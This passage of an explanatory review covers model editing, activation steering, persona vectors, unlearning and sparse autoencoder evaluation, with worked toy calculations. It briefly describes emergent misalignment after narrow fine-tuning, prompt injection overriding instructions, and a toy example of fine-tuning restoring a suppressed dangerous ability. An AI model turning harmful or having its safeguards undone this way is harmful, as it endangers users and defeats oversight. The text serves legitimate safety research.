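*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires W' to store the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula moves the value for k only halfway, to (1, 0.5), but it also moves the value for the other key less, to (0.6, 1.1) instead of (0.6, 1.4).

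MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). The first layer closes one-sixth of the gap between the current activation and the desired one, the second closes one-fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. MEMIT has to recompute the keys after editing each layer, because changing one layer alters the activations that reach the next.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of factual questions, into GPT-J. The edited model answered 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly, while its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model answered only 21.0% of the questions correctly, down from 26.4% before any editing. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000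 MEMIT edits to GPT-J take about nine hours, or roughly three seconds each.

The formula works poorly when a batch contains several facts about one subject. Suppose a batch contains both Norvik's new city and its new chief executive. Both facts have the same key, because it comes from the name "Norvik", but their desired values differ. A matrix can give only one value for each key, and the least-squares solution approximates the average of the two, so each fact gets about half of its intended change. Researchers have since proposed a variant, MEMIT-Merge, to deal with this conflict.

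Corrections also rarely arrive all at once, so a model may need many successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that editing GPT-J one fact at a time with MEMIT increasingly damaged other facts in the model. MEMIT still lost only about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

### Protecting the facts already stored

MEMIT discourages damage to old entries, and a newer method tries to rule it out. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for facts they want to preserve in a matrix K₀. They then build a projection P, a matrix that removes from any vector the part lying in directions that those keys occupy. If Δ is any change to the weights, then ΔP has no effect on the protected keys, because PK₀ = 0 and therefore

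(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

In the two-dimensional case, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) gives

P = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]], and Pk = (0.64, −0.48).

Putting P in the place of C⁻¹ in ROME's formula gives the change

[[0, 0], [1, −0.75]].

The value for k is again (1, 1). For the protected key, the second row adds 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so its value stays at (0.6, 0.8). The change is larger than before. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 1.25 instead of 1.

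A larger change can do more harm to unprotected keys. For a third key, (0.6, −0.8), the plain edit would shift the value by 0.6 and the projected edit would shift it by 1.2. The norm of the change also grows as the protected key gets closer to the one being edited. If the protected key were about (0.99, 0.14), the norm would be about 7. If the developer protected two keys pointing in different directions, they would span the whole plane, so P would be zero and no edit would be possible.

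Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts, so almost no direction is completely free. They count a direction as free if the protected keys have only small components along it, so the protection is approximate. The free space can also run out. If it has n dimensions, it can hold at most n independent edits exactly, and after that new edits have to be traded off against earlier ones.

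The full formula handles earlier edits with a penalty instead of a ban. With K_p for the keys of earlier edits and I for the identity matrix, it is

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The I discourages large changes. It would stop the two-dimensional edit after 39% of the distance, though it matters less when keys are long.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited prompts, and MEMIT on 65.7%. On GPT-J they succeeded on 99.8% and 98.6%, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model. AlphaEdit's projection only partly protected similar subjects in Llama-3-8B, where the score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT.

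### What else should change with the fact

A model edited to place Norvik's headquarters in Bergen should also place them in Vestland, Bergen's county, and include Norvik in a list of companies based in Bergen. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, and reports that prominent editing methods often failed to produce them. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences, and none more than two steps from the edited fact.

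These failures are unsurprising given how ROME works. It writes a new value for the key "Norvik", but a question about companies in Bergen starts from the key "Bergen", whose value the edit was designed to leave unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. To name the county, the model has to get from Norvik to Bergen and then from Bergen to Vestland. ROME chooses the new value only for its effect on the word "Bergen" in the output, without testing whether it also supports the second step.

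An edited model may also make false inferences from the new fact. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This is partly what a tester wants, since the model applied the new field in other sentences. But in a real correction, adding such unsupported details would be a serious problem.

Handling implied facts in weight editing is still an open problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to solve it. The simpler alternatives to weight editing also have trouble with implied facts.

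### Why the early success rates were too high

Most of the scores above come from tests that are easier than real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual test with a realistic one on questions a model had answered wrongly before the edit. They drew the questions from QAEdit, a set of 19,249 they compiled from three existing collections.

One of the questions asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test gives the model help that a real user would not. It uses exactly the same prompt as the editor did. It also uses teacher forcing, which means that it supplies the correct "Horacio" before checking the surname, even if the model would have written a different first name. It ignores any output beyond the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for each matching token.

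Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one after another in tests on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The table shows the success rates, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method. WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in added modules.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
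|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No correct tokens supplied | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME's largest drop is in the last row. Many edited models give the right answer first and then keep generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which would annoy a user but still give them the answer. Another gave "April 1st" and then wrongly added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". The last row therefore mixes failed edits with edits that worked but damaged the model's ability to finish an answer.

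The paper reports that editing succeeds in 38.5% of cases, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. That figure averages six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, including GRACE at 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% on the same model, and between 55.5% and 69.1% across the three models tested. On CounterFact, ROME kept 84 to 88% under the realistic test, so the harder questions in QAEdit also account for some of the fall. ROME answered only 41 to 57% of paraphrases correctly on QAEdit.

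A single edit with a good method works somewhat more often than not and has only minor side effects on unrelated questions. The results are far worse when edits accumulate. After 1,000 QAEdit edits in a row, ROME's realistic success rate was 0.1% on all three models, and the models could answer almost none of the unrelated questions. With FT-M, 23% to 53% of edits succeeded, but the models answered only 0.4% to 20% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE left answers to unrelated questions unchanged, but almost none of its edits succeeded.

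Batching helps MEMIT, as its design would suggest. It did best when Yang and colleagues gave it all 1,000 facts together, but no method they tested this way got above 30% on Llama-3-8B, whatever the batch size. In a smaller experiment, they gave MEMIT five batches of 20 facts. The edits from the first batch worked well at first but got worse with each later batch, and the edits from later batches were less successful to begin with.

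### Half a million corrections

Keeping a model up to date means changing far more than 1,000 facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) measured the scale of the task by comparing successive versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Between February and July 2024 they collected 506,035 questions about new or changed entries, and the five models they tested got about 82% of them wrong.

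They then updated these models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, in eight rounds. ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to the unedited model's level.

Retrieval did much better. Thede and colleagues stored every question with its answer and had the system add the two most similar entries to each prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the wording matched, 78.6% for rephrased questions, and 66.2% for questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate. Even with the whole collection stored, answering took at most twice as long. Accuracy on rephrased questions about older facts fell as the collection grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries.

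Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two facts, so it is not a working alternative to weight editing for them. For example, a database might record that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. If a user asks which company makes the product that podcasts are named after, a search on the question's wording may miss the second fact because the question doesn't include the word "iPod". The retrieval system found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models had trouble combining them.

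Developers who release a model's weights can't rely on retrieval, so their alternative to editing is fine-tuning. Thede and colleagues tested a common form called LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing ones. It learned new facts well for about the first 100,000 questions, then deteriorated. A simple remedy was to blend the newly trained matrices with the earlier ones after each round, giving one of the two sets a weight of 0.25. This version started more slowly but stayed stable over all eight rounds and ended ahead of every specialised editor, without adding computation when the model runs.

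### How far AlphaEdit extends the limit

Neither of these evaluations included AlphaEdit, which is designed for long series of edits. Two independent researchers, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), have since repeated the original experiments with the published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. At 2,000 edits, they obtained nearly the same success rates on all three original models. AlphaEdit also worked on some newer models, with success rates of 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B and 97.5% on Llama-3.2-3B.

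On Gemma-2-2B, AlphaEdit reached only 45.3%, and accuracy on zsRE questions fell from 10.9% before editing to 0.4%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to Gemma-2's design, which rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, so the value the editor writes is changed before it gets there. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but in their setup the unedited Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability when only "Paris" was correct. A working model would give "Paris" a higher probability, so the test may be at fault, and the result is poor evidence about AlphaEdit.

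They then went beyond the 3,000 edits of the original study. At 5,000 edits, success on CounterFact was between 48% and 49% for all four models they tested. An edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model producing nonsense would pass this test about half the time, so the scores don't show that half of the edits survived. Scores on paraphrases and similar subjects were also close to 50%, as one would expect if the models' answers no longer depended on the questions.

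The results at 10,000 edits are harder to believe. GPT-J rose back to 97.8%, and Llama-3-8B to 69.4%. A model that 5,000 edits had ruined should not recover after 5,000 more, and GPT-J's scores on general language tasks did not collapse in between. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from a fault in the evaluation. Until someone repeats the test, 5,000 is not a reliable figure for where AlphaEdit breaks down.

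The evidence of damage to Llama-3-8B is broader. Over the course of 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on a reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a developer who only wanted to update facts would also have weakened a safety behaviour.

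Editing may cause problems even at 2,000 edits. The edited models often wrote incoherent text, although their success rates matched the published ones. A bug in the code that generates text was probably part of the cause. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether another bug or the editing itself was responsible. Success rates based on probabilities would not reveal the difference, the weakness that Yang and colleagues had found in the usual tests.

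Yang, Thede, Suresh and their colleagues all edited research copies of open models with at most 8 billion parameters. None of them describes a company editing weights to maintain a product's facts, so their results cannot show how well such edits work with real users or in the much larger models that companies now sell.

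## Can a behaviour or an ability be changed through a model's internals?

Developers often want to change something broader than a fact, such as a model's habit of flattering users or its ability to help make weapons. They can steer the model while it runs, or they can use its internals during training, so that the finished model needs no steering.

### How a steering vector gets its direction and strength

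Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, build the usual steering vector, a difference of means, from 72 texts that express a concept and 72 that do not. At a chosen layer, it is

w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻),

where H⁺ holds the activations from texts with the concept and H⁻ holds the rest. They scale w to length 1 and replace each activation x with x + αw while the model writes. The strength α is the dose.

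Suppose the activations have two dimensions. If those with the concept are (4, 2) and (6, 4), their mean is (5, 3). If those without it are (1, −2) and (3, 0), their mean is (2, −1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8).

Wu and colleagues scale the steering strength to the concept's normal range by multiplying the highest activation along w in a set of texts by a factor. For each concept, they try 14 factors on five instructions, keep the one that scores best, and test it on five others.

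If the highest reading in the example is 20 and the factor is 0.4, then α is 8, and the activation (1, 1) becomes (5.8, 7.4). Its length grows from 1.4 to 9.4. Many models rescale the residual stream before each block, and rescaling this activation to its old length would shrink the original (1, 1) to less than a sixth of its size. Later blocks would then receive mostly the steering vector, whatever the sentence is about. This may be one reason why strongly steered models lose track of the question.

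In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength steadily made answers less relevant to the instruction, with every steering method they used. When they steered earlier layers, even the target concept became more prominent at first and then less so as the strength increased.

### Prompting and steering on AxBench

AxBench tests whether a method can make two open Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. It uses 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

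The prompting baseline puts an instruction about the concept, written by a language model, before the user's request. The results in the table are averages over two layers of each model. LoReFT fine-tunes a small set of changes to the activations, whereas LoRA changes the weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues propose, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | AUROC for detecting the concept | Steering score |
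|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by their detection accuracy made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

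*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) offers an explanation. In the two Gemma models, most features either responded to a concept in the input or pushed the output toward it, but few did both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE score on the larger model.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved SAE steering in another way, by matching features to the tags that users had given Stack Exchange posts and choosing a separate steering strength for each feature. On tags from several forums, steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting. However, the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts, and the tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on those concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the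 model, which makes it less useful in production.

AxBench's choice of task also favours prompting. Its concepts come from SAE feature labels, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes as often fine-grained, and models can easily follow an instruction to mention a topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a new steering method that scored below prompting on AxBench but above it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, in all three models tested. AxBench's ranking may therefore not apply when a company wants to change a model's character.

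### Steering that imitates a prompt

One 2026 method, from Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), has overtaken prompting on AxBench. To measure how a prompt changes a model's activations, they first ran the same answer through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. An instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes them by the same amount at every token.

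Their method learns where to push. At each token it replaces the activation x with

x + α · max(0, u·x + b) · z,

where z is the steering direction, and the learned vector u and number b set how strongly to apply it at that token. If u·x + b is negative, the activation stays as it is. Training adjusts u, b and z so that the steered activations resemble those the prompt produces. The strongest version, A-PSR, does this at every layer.

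A-PSR scored higher than prompting on both Gemma models, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. Each model was tested on one layer's set of concepts. A-PSR scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant.

Steering can also supplement a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions on four models with a single-layer version of their method. Adding steering to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 62–86% to 83–93%, but lowered coherence ratings by up to 6 points out of 100. For a developer whose prompt works most of the time, adding steering may be more useful than replacing the prompt with it.

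### Side effects that AxBench does not measure

AxBench measures whether a steered answer is fluent and relevant, but not whether the model has become worse at mathematics or easier to misuse. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added such tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. Their suite, SteerScope, covers knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness, and whether the model gives in to harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models.

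Yang and colleagues scaled eleven of these side effects to a common range and averaged them with equal weights. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects. For most methods with adjustable strength, concept expression and side effects rose together.

The next table shows some of the drawbacks for the smaller model, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. The first three columns of numbers are for English instructions, and the last two average the results for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

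| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

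A-PSR expressed the concept 0.36 points more strongly than prompting did but lost 0.37 points more in relevance. The difference of means did worse than prompting in every column. In other languages, it produced almost the same gain as in English but lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency. A team that tests a vector only in English could therefore miss much of this loss.

The simple vector achieved a relatively large part of its full effect with only a few training examples, whereas A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed many more to approach theirs.

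Applying the vector at low strength sometimes improved the model's performance on tests unrelated to the concept. These gains vanished or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, so they were not simply a result of disturbing the model a little. The vector probably affected other concepts along with the intended one. A developer can't assume that the next vector's side effects will also be beneficial.

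The methods ranked differently from one side effect to another, so a company that cares mostly about harmful requests needs the result for that measure alone rather than the equally weighted average. SteerScope provides strong evidence against steering for these two small models, but it does not show how a much larger model would respond.

### Vectors for personality traits

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the difference of means to character traits such as sycophancy. Their pipeline starts from a plain-language description of the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the developer computes a vector at each layer and keeps the one with the strongest steering effect. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The developer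 can also use the vector to monitor the trait.

Heyman and Vandeputte used this pipeline to compare steering with prompting. For each trait, it produced 20 questions, five instructions to show the trait and five to show its opposite. They sampled ten answers for each pairing of a question with an instruction, which gave 1,000 answers for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite. A language model then removed answers that were incoherent or did not follow the instruction. They tested the steering vectors on 20 new questions.

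A strong enough dose will produce almost any trait but make the answers less coherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each dose until the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The table gives the average trait score, out of 100, for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts.

| Model | Difference of means, one layer | A-PSR | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
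| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Steering with the plain vector made the model express the traits less than half as strongly as prompting did. When Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to fall to 80 out of 100, the vector's scores rose to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8. A-PSR closed the gap with prompting, so the weakness lay in how the plain vector steers the model, not in activation steering itself.

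These tests made models behave worse, whereas a developer would usually want to suppress such traits, and a method that can induce a trait will not necessarily suppress it. A prompt may also be less dependable than a steering vector against a hostile user, since Heyman and Vandeputte note that injected text can override it. A steering vector leaves no instruction in the prompt for the user to contradict, but their comparison did not include attacks, so it did not measure how much protection this gives.

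### Preventing a trait during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on narrow examples can change a model's character more widely. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's 2025 study of the effect linked it to SAE features for personas, the kinds of character a model can adopt. A developer who knows the direction of an unwanted trait can try to keep fine-tuning from strengthening that trait.

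One method adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

A toy case shows how this works. Suppose a single number s measures how flattering the model is, and the training examples have a flattery level of 3. Let s = a + p, where a comes from the model's weights and p from the added vector. Training changes a to minimise

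(a + p − 3)².

Without the vector, p is 0, so training moves a from 0 to 3 and the model learns to flatter its users. If the developer sets p to 3 during training, the model already fits the examples, so a stays at 0. When the developer removes the vector afterward, the model flatters users no more than it did before training.

The size of p matters here too. If p is 5, training moves a to −2 to compensate, and the finished model flatters less than the original, perhaps so little that it is rude.

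Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes a chosen direction from the activations during training, so the model cannot use it to fit the examples. In the toy case, s stays at 0 whatever a is, so changing a would not reduce the error. Training therefore leaves a unchanged and has to fit the examples by changing other parts of the model.

Both methods require the developer to know the right direction before training. If the data also teach something useful along that direction, such as warmth toward customers, the model may fail to learn it. Training may also produce the trait through a different direction that the developer has not blocked. Where the bad examples are easy to recognise, the obvious baseline is to delete them from the training data.

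### Suppressing an ability and removing it

A model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still contain the knowledge. Steering only suppresses the answer, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering vector. A change to the weights is harder to undo, but it may also leave the knowledge in place.

Further fine-tuning often restores abilities that a model seemed to have lost, and it can do so by accident. Heyman and Vandeputte cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can override the safeguards it acquired in earlier training.

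Suppose a model's output on a dangerous subject is y = g × k, where k stands for the stored knowledge and g for a gate that decides whether the model uses it. At first k is 5 and g is 1, so y is 5. A developer who trains the model to refuse might set g to 0, which makes y zero without touching k. An attacker then fine-tunes the model to bring y back to 5, minimising ½(gk − 5)². The slopes of this error are

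∂/∂g = (gk − 5)k = −25 and ∂/∂k = (gk − 5)g = 0.

With a step size of 0.02, a single step raises g to 0.5 and y to 2.5, half its original value. If the developer had instead removed the knowledge, leaving g at 1 and k at 0, the same step would raise both k and y to only 0.1. A real model's knowledge also consists of many separate facts, so the attacker would have to supply every fact that the model could not work out from what remained.

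This suggests a better test of removal than asking the model dangerous questions. A team can fine-tune both the edited model and a model that never had the knowledge on some of the missing material, then compare how fast they learn. If the edited model learns much faster, or recovers facts that were not in the new training data, the knowledge was still there. A low score on the questions immediately after the edit doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

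Once a model has spread an ability across its weights, finding and removing all of it is difficult. Selective gradient masking, which Anthropic described in December 2025, tries to avoid the problem by deciding during training where the ability will go. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on an example. The developer reserves some weights, θ_d, for the dangerous subject and leaves the others, θ_r, for everything else. When the model trains on a text labelled as dangerous, the method sets the gradient for θ_r to zero, so the step is

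θ_d ← θ_d − η∇_d and θ_r ← θ_r,

where η is the step size and ∇_d is the gradient for the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets θ_d to zero, which should delete the ability and leave the rest of the model usable. A company could also keep the full version for vetted users.

The developer has to choose the subject and label the texts before the main training run, so masking cannot repair a model that was trained without it. If some texts are not labelled, dangerous knowledge may end up in the ordinary weights. Subjects also overlap, so deleting virology may weaken the model's knowledge of medicine. A simpler alternative is to leave the labelled texts out of the training data, and masking has to work better than that to justify its extra complexity.

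### Detecting errors without correcting them

Probes can often detect when a model is likely to be wrong, so a developer may hope to correct the errors by steering the model along the direction the probe uses. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 500 trivia questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text after minor clean-up.

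For each model, Roy and colleagues trained linear probes to separate correct answers from wrong ones. They then took the difference between the two groups' average activations at the layer where the probe worked best. They added this vector at the last token of the prompt, using three strengths in each direction.

Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any model at any strength. Steering at a different layer made no difference, and neither did sampling tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

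A correction rate of exactly zero is hard to take at face value, and may point to a fault in the intervention or the scoring. The models' accuracy implies about 2,500 wrong answers, which would mean some 15,000 attempts if the researchers tried all six strengths on each. When a model samples at random, some wrong answers should become right by chance, even without steering. Roy and colleagues do not report how often steering changed an answer at all, a figure that would help to rule out a fault.

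There are still good reasons to expect such steering to fail. Suppose a model's activation contains one number for how obscure a question seems and another for how strongly the model recalls an answer. The model makes more errors on obscure questions, so a probe that reads the first number will predict errors. Lowering that number would make the question seem familiar without giving the model the missing fact.

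The same vector is also used for every question, so it cannot supply individual answers such as "Oslo" or "1912". At best, it could make the model rely more on information it already stores or answer "I don't know", which this study would score as a failure.

Steering may work better when a model knows the right answer but tends to give another. This is more likely on questions about common misconceptions, like those in the truthfulness test TruthfulQA. The new method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* outscored prompting on that test. The failure on trivia therefore does not show that steering can never make a model more truthful.

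The study has other limits. Roy and colleagues steered at one token and one layer, while A-PSR acts on many tokens and every layer. Six of the seven models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and the largest was far smaller than the models companies now sell. The study gives developers reason to distrust an untested steering vector, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

Roy and colleagues also compared the probes with output confidence, which they computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

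| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, output confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence was the better detector in the five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap in these results is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the paper's text gives it as 0.157. Obeso and colleagues' probes had a clear advantage on long answers, but not always on short trivia questions like these. Roy and colleagues had only 500 questions for training and testing, which may have limited their probes' performance.

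Roy and colleagues see timing as the probe's main advantage, because it can flag a question before the model writes anything. The signal at that point was weak, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66 in the four largest models. In two models it was significantly stronger before the answer than four tokens into it (p = 0.012 and p = 0.038). Neither result survives the correction they name for testing seven models, which requires a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, although they say the first does.

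A system can also get an early warning without a probe. The model computes its probabilities for the first token in the same pass over the prompt that a probe uses, so the system can check how uncertain the prediction is before showing the user anything. Roy and colleagues did not test this simpler signal. If either the probe or this signal proves accurate enough, the system could respond to a flagged question by searching for the missing fact, which a steering vector cannot supply.

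## Do sparse autoencoders and circuits explain models well enough to act on?

SAE features made poor steering vectors on AxBench, but researchers originally developed SAEs to list the concepts a model uses. With an accurate and complete list, a developer could look for dangerous concepts, find the ones behind an unwanted behaviour and change them. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), researchers hoped in 2022 to enumerate every feature in a model, and suggested in 2023 that this might help people verify that a model will never lie.

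In 2023, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. By 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had been trained on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *EIS XIII*, a critique of Anthropic's SAE research up to May 2024, objected that the company had yet to show that SAEs had any practical advantage over simpler methods.

### What the reconstruction score leaves out

An SAE learns its approximation x̂ of an activation x by minimising the average of

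‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where the second term is the penalty on the feature strengths a. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest.

Researchers usually report the quality of the approximation as explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where E is an average over many tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. This remainder may be noise, but it may also contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, or structure that a few straight directions cannot capture. The model's later layers read the whole activation, including the part that the SAE misses.

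A dictionary can have high explained variance and still miss a rare concept. Suppose the average squared distance of activations from their mean, ‖x − x̄‖², is 100, and a concept with strength 5 appears at one token in 100,000. A dictionary without that concept has an extra squared error of 25 at those tokens, or 0.00025 averaged over all tokens. Explained variance falls by 0.0000025, which is too little to notice even if the concept is important to monitor, such as nerve agents.

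Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They added up about 20 of these for each activation, using some much more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Real concepts are not random, independent directions, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

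A dictionary can score better on the training objective while explaining the model worse. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a direction u and "lion" by a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1. The activation for "lion" is u + v, and the activation for any other word starting with L is u. A dictionary that contains u and v represents "lion" using both directions at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary that contains u and (u + v)/√2 represents "lion" using only the second direction, at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

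Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so training favours the second, which is sparser. In the second, the "starts with L" feature does not activate on "lion", which researchers call feature absorption. Someone who labelled the feature from its strongest examples would not notice this exception.

### Good scores from random networks

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels and test them. In one test, a language model receives texts with certain tokens marked and predicts from the label whether those tokens activate the feature. A good label gives an AUROC well above 0.5.

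In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared label scores for SAE features from trained and random versions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made the random versions by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. These versions had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings their features scored similarly to those from the trained models. The trained and random versions were easier to tell apart in the smallest models.

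As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Label scores then fell close to chance, which suggests why the random networks had scored so well. A random network still starts from the same vector for every occurrence of "Paris", so an SAE can find a "Paris" feature, which is easy to label.

The features did differ in how abstract they were. In the random networks they responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. SAEs therefore do pick up some of what a model has learned, but a high average label score does not show that they have. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network and measure how abstract the features are.

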